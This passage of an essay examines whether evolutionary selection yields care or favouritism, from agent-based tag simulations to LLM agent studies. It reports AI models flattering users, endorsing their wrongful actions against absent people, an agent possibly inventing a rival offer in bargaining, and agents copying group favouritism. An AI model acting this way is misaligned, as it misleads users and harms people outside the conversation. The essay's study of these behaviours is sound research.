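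Each cycle has four steps:

1. A new agent with a random tag and random rules arrives on an empty square.
2. Every agent starts with a 12% chance of reproducing and decides whether to help each of its neighbors, of which it has at most four. Helping lowers the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbor's by 3.
3. In random order, each agent gets its chance to reproduce. If it succeeds and there is an empty square beside it, a copy appears there. The tag and each rule have a 0.5% chance of mutating.
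4. Each agent dies with a probability of 10%.

After 2,000 cycles, about 75% of the agents helped only agents with their own tag, 15% helped everyone, 8% helped nobody and 2% helped only agents with other tags. Doubling or halving the main settings made little difference. The winners give outsiders no help but don't attack them, whereas the fighters in Choi and Bowles's model of war do.

Agents that help everyone lose mainly to agents that help only their own tag and take help from other tags without returning it, rather than to free riders. In 2013 Max Hartshorn, Artem Kaznatcheev and Thomas Shultz tested this by removing one strategy at a time. When they removed the agents that help only their own tag, universal helpers made up about 84% of the population, even though free riders were still present.

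This happens where clusters with different tags meet. Suppose an agent that helps only its own tag has three neighbors like itself and, across the border, one universal helper with another tag. Its chance of reproducing is 12 + 3 × (3 − 1) + 3 = 21%. The universal helper also has three neighbors like itself, but it helps the agent across the border and gets nothing back, so its chance is 12 + 3 × (3 − 1) − 1 = 17%. When a square between them becomes empty, the agent that helps only its own tag is more likely to fill it.

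Borders between groups matter little while the grid is mostly empty. Hartshorn and his colleagues followed 50 simulated worlds. Agents that helped everyone took an early lead in 16, agents that helped only those sharing their tag led in another 16, and the remaining 18 were close. By about cycle 300 the grid had filled up, and agents that helped only their own tag went on to dominate in all 50. Helping outsiders can therefore look successful while there is room for everyone to grow. The same might be true of AI agents in a young market.

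The winning strategy doesn't produce the largest population. Worlds that contained only universal helpers supported an average of 1,707 agents, compared with 1,615 where everyone helped only agents with their own tag and 659 where nobody helped. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* also finds that more cooperation evolves when the model has no groups. Tags therefore restrict who receives help and are not the source of the cooperation.

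The cooperation comes from kinship, because offspring appear next to their parents. Researchers who later traced the agents' ancestry found that 89% of neighbors with the same tag descended from the same immigrant, so neighbors who shared a tag were usually related. When the researchers added agents that could recognize relatives, those agents grew to 76% of the population, and agents that helped their own tag fell to 16%. When they instead made tags unreliable by giving offspring a different tag from their parent 30% of the time, agents that helped everyone overtook those that favored their own tag.

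The result also depends on each agent having few neighbors. With 16 neighbors instead of four, agents that helped nobody were as common as those that helped agents with their own tag. When agents met four random partners per cycle from the whole population, 86% helped nobody and only about 10% helped agents with their own tag.

An AI's brand or model family could serve as a tag, but this model predicts favoritism only if the AI deals mostly with members of its own lineage. Agents that work together inside one company might meet that condition. An agent that books classes and buys goods across the internet meets agents from many lineages, and the model predicts little help of any kind there. It does not support the idea that AIs would side with one another simply because they are all AIs.

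### Feeding one's own offspring

Hammond and Axelrod gave their agents rules for helping, and selection chose among those rules. Taylor-Davies and colleagues started with random neural networks and tested whether helping would evolve at all. Up to 2,500 agents live on a grid with plants to eat. Each sees the squares around it and can move, turn, eat, reproduce, feed the agent in front of it or do nothing. Acting uses energy, and an agent that runs out dies. Feeding another agent transfers 20 units of energy, as much as an adult gets from eating a plant.

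Agents that gather enough energy can reproduce, without anyone scoring them, and their offspring inherit slightly altered networks. The agents can see which others are infants and which are their own offspring, but no one programs them to treat either differently. A parent that feeds its young has less energy for its own survival and reproduction.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues made life harder for infants by reducing the energy they got from food, or by making their attempts to eat or move fail more often. Adults were unaffected, so a meal became more valuable to the infant (Hamilton's b), while the parent lost no more by giving it up (c). As predicted, in simulations where being fed lengthened an infant's life more, agents fed others more and gave more of the food to their own offspring.

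Parents and young are often close together, so the researchers adjusted their measure of that preference for how often agents face their own offspring. If 60% of feedings go to the feeder's offspring, but agents are facing their offspring 40% of the time that they face anyone, selectivity is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Differences in selectivity accounted for about 71% of the variation in how much feeding occurred across all the simulations. In simulations where agents fed others often, they usually also favored their own young.

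The researchers then removed two possible causes of this preference, one at a time. When agents could no longer tell which infants were their own, the link between a meal's value and the amount of feeding weakened. It weakened much more when newborns appeared at random places on the grid. Random birthplaces had also removed most of the cooperation in Hammond and Axelrod's model.

Distance is probably part of the explanation. An agent can feed only the agent directly in front of it, so a parent can't feed a newborn on the far side of the grid even if it would recognize it. A parent that can't recognize its young will often be right to feed an infant beside it, like a bank swallow that feeds whatever chick is in its burrow. Distance is less of an obstacle for AI agents, which can send messages or money to a copy anywhere, so recognition could matter more for them than it did on the grid.

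The simulation doesn't show how evolved networks would treat siblings or useful strangers. The networks could identify only their direct offspring, and they had no memory, so they couldn't return a favor to a particular agent.

### Four kinds of concern in language-model agents

Agents that run on language models can remember who helped them, talk before they act and misjudge one another. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) placed such agents, running on GPT-5-mini, in a text-based world of hunter-gatherers. The agents can gather plants safely or hunt animals at some risk, and hunting works better in a team. They can also share health points, talk, rob, fight and have children.

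Each simulation started with eight agents, two each of four types. Selfish agents have children but don't look after them. Kin-focused agents care for their families and treat everyone else as a means to an end. Reciprocal agents care about those who show similar concern for others, and universal agents care about everyone. Children always inherit their parent's type.

Zhou and colleagues ran 20 simulations in four settings. In the first, food was plentiful, agents could see one another's types, and they had two rounds of talking and sharing before each action. Each of the other settings changed one of these conditions. For each type, the table shows the number of runs in which at least one agent was alive at step 80. Several types could survive in the same run.

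| Setting | Runs | Selfish | Kin-focused | Reciprocal | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types, two rounds | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| One round of talking and sharing | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In the first setting, universal agents helped kin-focused ones early on. The kin-focused agents benefited from the group's efforts and put their surplus into their children, until their families were large enough to survive by cooperating among themselves. Something similar happened at the border between clusters in the tag model, where agents with narrower concern lived partly off those with broader concern.

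When food was scarce, reciprocal agents shared it fairly among themselves and shut out free riders. Selfish agents sometimes killed each other because each expected the other to compete and never help. When agents had only one round to talk, kin-focused agents often stayed away from joint hunts because they wanted a clear agreement before taking the risk. Universal agents joined without a clear agreement, and reciprocal agents quickly picked out cooperative partners.

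Hiding the types hurt reciprocal agents most, because they sometimes mistook a cooperative agent for a selfish one and refused to work with it. Universal agents couldn't make this mistake because they helped regardless of type. Their behavior was also hard to misread, so they soon gained a good reputation. Zhou and colleagues conclude that judging others has drawbacks, and that universal concern does best when those drawbacks are large.

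The hidden-type runs fit this conclusion, but the runs with only one round of talking, which Zhou and colleagues also cite, do not, because reciprocal agents survived three of them and universal agents two. Zhou and colleagues also describe reciprocal morality as one of the two most stable kinds, but in the first setting it survived no more often than selfishness.

With so few runs, some of the differences may be luck. Universal agents survived all four runs with hidden types and four of the eight runs in the first setting. If hiding types made no difference, a gap that large in that direction would still appear about 14% of the time. The evidence that kin-focused agents depend on favorable conditions is stronger. They survived six of eight runs in the first setting and two of twelve in the others, a gap that chance alone would produce about 2% of the time. They also came out ahead in the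 first setting when Zhou and colleagues used other language models, in seven of eight runs with Qwen-3.5 and five of eight with Kimi-K2.5.

A more basic limit is that the researchers assigned each agent's concern in its prompt, and that concern never mutated. Suppose an agent with universal concern had a child that helped everyone except those too weak to hunt. That child would save food and lose few useful partners, so its kind might spread. The simulation can't produce such a child, so it shows which of four fixed types survive together, but not whether universal concern would stay universal under selection.

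There was also no rival community to fight or outgrow, and nearly everyone a universal agent helped could later hunt with it. The language model had already learned about fairness and family from human writing, and models show favoritism even without being put under selection. The survival of universal agents is therefore good evidence that broad generosity can help agents survive among potential partners, but weak evidence about generosity toward strangers with nothing to offer.

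### Separating selection from rewriting

Agents can also write their own strategies, so selection isn't limited to a fixed list. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which 12 agents play a giving game. In each round, one agent in a pair chooses how much of its resources to give away, and the other receives double that amount. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can't return the gift. But a donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner had given before that, and sometimes one step further back. A generous agent can therefore gain a reputation that leads others to give to it.

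After 12 rounds, the richest half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, modified them and joined the next generation. Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, those on GPT-4o became less so, and those on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little. All three models are now long out of date. Claude's result also depended on how generous the first generation was. Generosity took hold in the three runs where that generation gave away at least half its resources on average, but not in the two where it gave 44% and 47%.

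Reputation seems to have mattered, since cooperation among the Claude agents grew less when donors could see only the recipient's own last gift. But it is uncertain how much of the growth came from selection, because new agents don't copy a strategy exactly. New Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents often gave less.

Suppose survivors and eliminated agents are equally generous, and each new agent gives 4 percentage points more than its advisers. New agents make up half of the next generation, so average giving rises by 2 points even though selection did not favor generous agents. In the Price equation, this change comes entirely from transmission between parent and offspring. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out this kind of bias in new agents.

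In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same multiplication and subtraction problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. Agents that went bankrupt disappeared, and a language model wrote replacements by varying the prompts of the most profitable survivors.

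In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote, so they broke even at 100 tokens. A third, neutral condition had no money. Each round, two randomly chosen agents disappeared, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced them. Any trend in that condition had to come from the rewriting or from chance.

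Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market where mistakes cost money, and from 38% to 67% in the neutral condition. The smaller rise could be chance, with only ten runs per condition. But it is about half as large as the other rise, and without the neutral condition Pilgrim and colleagues might have credited the whole improvement to selection. Final accuracy was still significantly higher where mistakes cost money than in the neutral condition, so selection did contribute.

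When tokens cost money, agents cut their writing from 309 to 160 tokens per answer, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Prompts telling the agent to show no reasoning and stay silent spread through the population. This model needs to write out its work to get such problems right, so selection for brevity also selected against accuracy, even though no one had rewarded wrong answers. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

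The agents didn't know that they could go bankrupt, received no feedback and remembered nothing between rounds, so they could not have planned to give customers cheap, useless answers. Vallinder and Hughes, by contrast, told their agents that the best-performing half would survive, so some of those agents' behavior may have been strategic.

Pilgrim and colleagues' agents never dealt with one another, and the experiment didn't measure care. Still, concern for third parties could disappear in the same way as accuracy. A considerate agent might use tokens to check whose gym booking it is about to cancel. If users paid for tokens and nobody penalized agents for strangers' losses, agents that skipped this check would be cheaper and could spread, even if no user wanted strangers to suffer.

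### Motives that include someone else

An agent may know that someone needs help and still have no reason to give it. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, used reinforcement learning to study this difference between knowing about a need and having a reason to help. The agents learned from reward and left no offspring, so the experiment did not involve selection.

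In the simplest version, one agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that has no other way to get any. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. The agent with the food earns reward for bringing its own energy back up. Yoshida and Man varied whether this agent could see its partner's energy and whether its reward also counted its partner's energy, at half the weight of its own.

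The agent kept feeding itself even when it could see its partner's need, and the partner soon starved. When the partner's energy counted toward the agent's own reward, the agent learned to share, and both survived much longer. With the shared reward alone, it passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it. When it could also see the partner's need, it passed food mainly when the partner's energy was low. Results were similar in two larger environments where agents had to carry food to each other.

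Balogh's proof covered learners whose goals and inputs both ignored the other person. Yoshida and Man's experiment suggests that giving a learner information about the other person isn't enough on its own. This is expected, because an agent trained on reward learns to pursue whatever earns it reward. It is harder to explain where a shared reward would come from if no designer put it there.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) suggests that care could grow out of an agent's own vulnerability. An agent that can break down or die needs to keep its future options open. Those options often depend on other agents being able to act, so it would have a reason to protect those agents. This proposal is theoretical, and it gives an agent a reason to protect only those it depends on.

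In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used selection to shape how much agents cared about one another's rewards. Five agents at a time played a game in which apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. Cleaning earns no reward, and everyone can eat the resulting apples. During its life, each agent learned from the apples it collected and from an internal reward that depended on how well all five players were doing. A small network that evolved over generations calculated the internal reward.

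When each agent had its own network and played with random partners, selection favored networks that benefited the agents carrying them. The agents collected almost no apples, like agents with no internal reward. The harvest became large when Wang and colleagues grouped together agents that had recently cleaned a lot. The same grouping didn't increase the harvest for agents without an internal reward, perhaps because each agent kept learning that cleaning didn't increase its own reward.

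In one version, all five players in a game shared one reward network, and selection kept or dropped it according to their total harvest, while the rest of each agent evolved according to its own harvest. This worked as well as matching cooperative agents with each other, even though partners were random. The evolved network made other agents' rewards rewarding in themselves, much like the coupling that Yoshida and Man set by hand.

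The method resembles Muir's selection of whole cages of hens and has the same limit, since selection depended only on how the five players did. If cleaning had sent the pollution downstream to someone else's orchard, selection would not have discouraged it. The agents also knew exactly how well the others were doing, which real agents often won't.

### Who could repay the help

These experiments differ in what agents pass on, whom they meet, and whether agents from other families or groups could reward them for helping.

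| Experiment | What agents inherit | Who interacts | Can outsiders reward help? | Who gets help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and Axelrod | A tag and two rules | Neighbors, mostly relatives | No | Mostly the same tag |
| Taylor-Davies and colleagues | Network weights | Agents on adjacent squares | No, since agents have no memory | Own offspring above others |
| Zhou and colleagues | One of four fixed types | A small community | Yes, by hunting or sharing | Depends on the surviving types |
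| Vallinder and Hughes | Advice that new agents rewrite | Pairs that never meet again | Yes, through reputation | Generous partners, in some runs |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Prompts that a model rewrites | Nobody | No | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Motives and learned behavior | Five players | No outsiders present | Fellow players, if the group's harvest counts |
| Yoshida and Man | Nothing, since agents only learn | Two partners | No outsiders present | The partner, if its energy counts |

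In the experiments with selection, help for unrelated agents lasted mainly when those agents could repay it, when others rewarded a good reputation, or when researchers arranged the groups or scored each group as a whole. Without any of these conditions, most help went to relatives. This agrees with Lo and Zhao's theorem, in which selection favors help only if rewards reach helpers more often than they reach non-helpers.

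The tag model is an imperfect guide to how AIs would treat people, though, because its outsiders compete with the helper for space. Rival AIs might compete with an AI in this way, but humans wouldn't.

Suppose two agents each have three helpful neighbors of their own tag and a human as the fourth. The agent that helps the human has a 17% chance of reproducing, while the one that doesn't has an 18% chance. This gap of 1 percentage point is smaller than the 4-point gap at the border between tags, so selection would remove care for humans more slowly than care for rival agents. It would still remove care for humans unless the human could raise the chance of reproducing by more than 1 point for agents that helped, and only for them.

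## Do today's AI models favor their user or their group?

Developers train commercial AI models to imitate human writing, adjust them using people's ratings, and then choose which candidates to release. Favoritism can arise at any of these steps, but only the last step is selection.

### How ratings reward agreement

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

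OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest increase in the weight given to users' ratings can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and an agreeable one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for a fifth of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for two-fifths, the agreeable answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. When a user complains about a colleague, the ratings include the user's opinion of the answers but not the colleague's.

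OpenAI then had to decide whether to release the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released it. This decision was a form of selection, and it pushed the model in the same direction as training had. After a weekend of monitoring, OpenAI reversed the decision and said it would add sycophancy tests before future releases.

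### Taking the user's side against someone absent

A model's flattery affects other people most when the user is in a dispute with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The researchers also gave the models statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. When the models took a clear position, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

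The human figure for the Reddit posts is 0% only because the researchers chose posts that the forum had condemned. But the finding also held when they used crowdworkers' judgments instead. Across all the material, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

The researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to measure the effect on users. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to make amends, for example by apologizing. When participants wrote to the other person in a conflict, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one.

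The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain part of the effect. The experiments had no neutral version, so they can't show how much the endorsement discouraged people from making amends and how much the criticism encouraged them. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval anyway.

Participants also trusted the endorsing chatbot more, rated its replies as better and said they were more likely to use it again. Cheng and colleagues didn't observe whether they did use it again. If users do return more often to chatbots that endorse them, their choices reward a model for taking their side.

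If those choices were steadily selecting for flattery, newer models should flatter more. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) finds only weak signs of this. Every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, and the first few models released were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but the increase since 2024 has been small and statistically insignificant. Selection might still favor flattery while developers' training against it offsets the effect.

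Some of this favoritism appears only when a model is talking to the user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent assessments of a conflict with what they told the user about it. All seven shifted from blaming the user to clearing them more often than the reverse. Ignorance of the other person's side can't explain these shifts, because the conflict was the same each time. The models shifted less on matters of opinion, where they softened their disagreement with a view but rarely went as far as endorsing it.

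### Clearing both sides

Two flatmates who have quarreled might each ask the same chatbot who was at fault. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested this situation with 1,000 conflicts from Reddit, each told once by each party. In separate conversations, models gave a short verdict on whether the teller was in the wrong. The table shows how often they judged neither teller to be in the wrong, in the consumer app and through the developer interface.

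| Model | Consumer app | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

For three of the four models, the version that the public uses took the teller's side more often. An impartial judge might not score zero, because in some quarrels neither person is to blame, but that can't explain the differences between the columns, since the conflicts were the same in both. Consumer apps may add hidden instructions, safety filters or memory of earlier chats, and the study can't show which of these mattered. A company can probably change how far its chatbot sides with users without training a new model.

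The study's data come from April and May 2026, and companies have released newer models since. Klem and Peters also measured three subtler forms of flattery, such as softening criticism. Unlike the test with two tellers, these measures relied on GPT-4o to score the replies, and its scores matched human annotators' only modestly.

### Agents that bargain for a user

An agent that bargains for its user can take money from someone else, while a chatbot that sides with its user only gives advice. Companies already sell agents that phone other firms to lower a customer's bills or cancel a subscription. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that developers have mostly trained and tested agents to deal with one person, the one in the conversation. A negotiating agent talks to its user's opponent, so being helpful to whoever is in the conversation can harm the user.

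This can distinguish loyalty to a user from a trained habit of pleasing people, because a loyal agent would favor its absent user over whoever it is talking to. Selection by users should favor loyalty.

Some researchers want to train agents to be loyal to their users. *Loyal Agents* (2026) defines this loyalty as keeping the other side from inferring the user's private information and not letting manipulative messages sway the agent's decisions. During training, another language model plays the other side, and the agent's reward depends on what that model infers.

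Suppose a user tells an agent to sell a car for at least $9,000. If the agent tells the buyer this figure, it will probably get little more. It can instead honestly decline to name a minimum, or it can invent a rival offer of $11,000. Both responses keep the $9,000 figure secret, so a definition of loyalty based on secrecy doesn't rule out the lie.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents that bargain on a person's behalf against five duties. Four protect the user: the agent must accept no deal below the user's limit, stay within its authority, keep secrets, and press on when the other side stalls. The fifth is not to make false claims to the other side, but the benchmark's candor score measures whether the agent misreports an offer to its own user. An agent could do well on such a score while treating people outside the bargain badly. Bird's agent, for example, never negotiated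 with the gym member it removed from the waiting list.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers' rules give some weight to people other than those a model serves. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls those whose instructions Claude should follow "principals" and says Claude should still care about the well-being of other people it deals with. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. By default, instructions from anyone else, such as the sender of an email the model reads, have no authority. The Model Spec protects outsiders mainly by limiting the harm a model may help to cause.

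Both documents therefore allow a model to work for its user within limits, though Anthropic's is more explicit that the model should consider the other side. But written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. A few months after Anthropic published the constitution, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its consumer app cleared both sides in 38% of conflicts. That test only partly checks how Claude treats absent people, because a short verdict left no room to ask about the other person or suggest an apology.

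### Groups with arbitrary names

An agent might also side with other agents, whether or not this helps its user. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies. A typical society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and saw a record of what it had given and received. It then made a series of separate test decisions.

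In one version of these decisions, the agent had to give away all ten points, as in Tajfel's experiments with schoolboys. In the other, it could keep some. Favoritism was the number of points given to the agent's own group minus the number given to the other group. Chen measured the effect of group names by showing or hiding them when agents had no history, and the effect of history by adding the record of earlier rounds while the names stayed visible.

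When agents could not keep points for themselves, a label alone often produced strong favoritism. In GPT-5.6 Terra, it added 9.6 points, close to the maximum of 10. When agents could keep points, the label's effect in that model fell to 2.3 points, while the effect of history rose from 0.4 to 7.8. In that version, history added roughly 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. This effect grew with the number of rounds before leveling off, and it extended to strangers who carried the same label.

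Part of this contrast arises because an agent that keeps some of its points has fewer left to divide unequally. When Chen added the option to keep points to one prompt, agents kept about four and the label's effect was about 2.6 points. If they showed no favoritism without labels, they gave about 4.3 points to their own group and 1.7 to the other, so their own group still got 72% of what they gave. In the version where agents couldn't keep points, Chen found a label effect of 6.2 in GPT-4.1 Mini, which corresponds to 81%. The label's effect therefore fell less as a share of the points given than it did in raw points.

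The same problem affects the history result. In nearly all the OpenAI models, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points without a history and at most 2.8 with one. An agent that always gives three-quarters of its donated points to its own group would show favoritism of 2 when it gives away four points and 5 when it gives away all ten. Some of the history effect may therefore come from agents giving away more points, even if they divide them in the same proportions.

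Chen then replaced the real history with a scripted one, and greater generosity can't explain the results. Agents that saw each group favor itself usually did the same. When they saw everyone split evenly, their favoritism almost disappeared. When they saw their own group favor the other group, agents from all 18 models did so too. The table shows favoritism, in points, for six of the models.

| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costly | Script: each group favors itself | Script: own group favors the other |
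|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | −5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do and have no fixed preference for their own side. They also consider how individuals have treated them. In one script, each group favored its own members, but one member of the agent's group had been stingy to the agent and one outsider had been generous to it. The 11 stronger OpenAI models favored the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favored their own group.

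### Models that split evenly

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favoritism after playing real rounds. Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. But Astra and Sonnet followed a scripted history of favoritism about as strongly as GPT-4.1 Mini did. They had seemed impartial in the real rounds because every agent started by splitting evenly, which left no favoritism to copy. Astra's favoritism was 5.0 when it saw only other agents' biased choices and 0.2 when it saw only biased choices attributed to itself.

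In a market where agents from many companies interact, Astra or Sonnet might therefore start to favor a group after meeting agents that already do. Opus seems more resistant. It copied some generosity toward the other group but hardly any favoritism toward its own. Chen's results don't show whether Anthropic trained this difference deliberately.

### How strong the loyalty is

In other scripts, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the rest went along. Most models then kept eight or nine of their ten points for themselves. A public reprimand of the two members by the rest of the group restored the models' favoritism better than an apology or the return of the points. In GPT-5.6 Terra, favoritism was later 2.3 if nothing was done, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the points were returned and 9.3 after a reprimand. This fits Chen's explanation, since a reprimand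 shows the agent what its group approves of.

Agents seldom left their group for a richer one when they were free to, and most said that its members had treated them well. But after a scripted move to a new group, agents running on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favored strangers with the new group's label over strangers with the old one, so their loyalty to strangers depended on their own current label.

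The size of these effects depends on wording. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the history effect in GPT-4.1 Mini disappeared. It was clearly present under every wording only in nine stronger models. In most of these decisions, the points had no use outside the game, so giving them up is a weak test of care. An agent that shares points freely might still refuse to share its user's money.

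Kin selection can't explain the favoritism. The agents in each society ran on the same model, so an agent was as closely related to members of the other group as to members of its own. The experiment also didn't copy successful agents or remove unsuccessful ones. The agents changed their behavior because of the text they read, which is why Chen could reverse it within a single script.

### Believing someone similar

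Agents can also favor their group when deciding whom to believe. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a persona, such as a software engineer who values logic, and asked it a question with a known answer. The agent then heard from two others, one with a similar persona and one with a different persona, and answered again. The agents ran on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, which are all old models now.

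When both of the others gave wrong answers, agents adopted the similar one's answer more often than the dissimilar one's. On one set of difficult questions, the gap between these rates for GPT-4o was 4 percentage points when one persona was only slightly more similar to its own than the other, and 21 points when the difference in similarity was as large as possible. With that largest difference, GPT-4o was right 53% of the time when both of the others were wrong, 58% when only the dissimilar one was right, and 87% when only the similar one was right.

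Hiding the personas largely removed the bias, so the agents were responding to those descriptions. Telling the agents to ignore similarity when judging an answer also helped, and it helped more than either of two longer procedures that made them reason through both sides.

This kind of favoritism may involve no loyalty. In Lei and colleagues' example, the software engineer hears from a data scientist and an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. Someone playing the engineer might trust the data scientist because the two think alike. People often trust those who think as they do, and the models were playing human characters, so the most natural explanation is that they were imitating human text. The experiment also measures trust rather than care, because believing a similar agent doesn't require giving anything up.

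### Preferring text written by AI

In 2025 Walter Laurito, Jan Kulveit and colleagues reported that language models prefer what other language models write. They asked models to choose between two descriptions of a product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by AI. The models chose the AI-written version more often than a small group of human participants did. If the AI's descriptions had simply been better, people should have preferred them as strongly.

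This finding comes closest to Hendrycks's prediction that AIs would favor other AIs. If companies let models screen job applications or choose suppliers, people who do their own writing could lose out to those who use AI. But a model may prefer AI-written text because the style is familiar from its training, without being disposed to benefit the writer.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by having editors rewrite human descriptions in an AI's style and AI descriptions in a person's style, without changing the facts. If models then preferred the text in an AI's style, familiarity would explain the preference. If they still favored the text an AI had originally written, especially an AI from their own lineage, nepotism would become more plausible. But a trained preference could produce the same result, so researchers would also need evidence that favoring AI text had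 helped some models spread.

### Imitation, feedback or selection?

Heylighen argues that models learn their values from human writing. If so, they could pick up favoritism before anyone rated their answers, because people flatter, take their friends' side and trust those who resemble them.

Researchers can check this for flattery by testing a model after each stage of its training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models this way, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published the intermediate versions. Each model first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then to produce the kind of answer that raters prefer.

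After learning only to predict text, the models agreed with a user's stated opinions about 71% or 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. A person's writing usually stays consistent with the views they just stated, so a model that continues the text will tend to agree. Tülu 3's score on a measure of social flattery rose from 48% to 75% when it learned to imitate example answers, and was 74% after training on preferences. Across three measures and three models, training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

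This doesn't necessarily contradict what happened to GPT-4o, because preferences still pushed these models toward flattery. Yang and colleagues used a measure based on the models' internal activity and found that the answers raters preferred were more sycophantic on average than the ones they rejected. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples to imitate as examples of preferences. A developer that gave users' ratings more weight, as OpenAI did, could get a larger effect.

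Many of the example answers also came from larger commercial models that had learned from ratings. A small model that imitates those answers can pick up the effects of the ratings without being trained on ratings itself. OpenAI, too, says that it trains models on ideal answers written by humans "or existing models". Researchers could separate the two influences by training identical models, one only on example answers from people and the other only on answers from models trained on ratings. They would have to match the two sets for topic and quality, because the answers people write to someone asking for advice may also be flattering.

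Training a model on an older model's answers is also a form of inheritance. If developers keep the models that users like and train the next ones on those models' answers, flattery could pass from one generation to the next and spread by selection. Testing one model at each stage of its training can't detect this, because the tests start after the developer has chosen the training examples.

Developers could measure selection directly if they tested every candidate, not only the one they release. Suppose five candidates side with users in 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% of conflicts, an average of 40%. If users like the 50% candidate best and the developer releases it, selection has added 10 percentage points. If further training then lowers the figure to 46%, training has removed 4. The Price equation divides change in the same way. One release could be a coincidence, so developers would have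 to repeat the comparison over many releases to check whether users consistently prefer the more flattering candidates.

A useful test of group favoritism would be to put agents from two model families in Chen's societies, with members of both in each group. Agents that conform to their group would favor others with the same label, whichever model those ran on, while agents that favor their lineage would favor copies of their own model in either group, provided they could recognize them. If agents did favor copies of their own model, researchers could repeat the test on earlier versions to see whether the preference had become more common as some versions replaced others.
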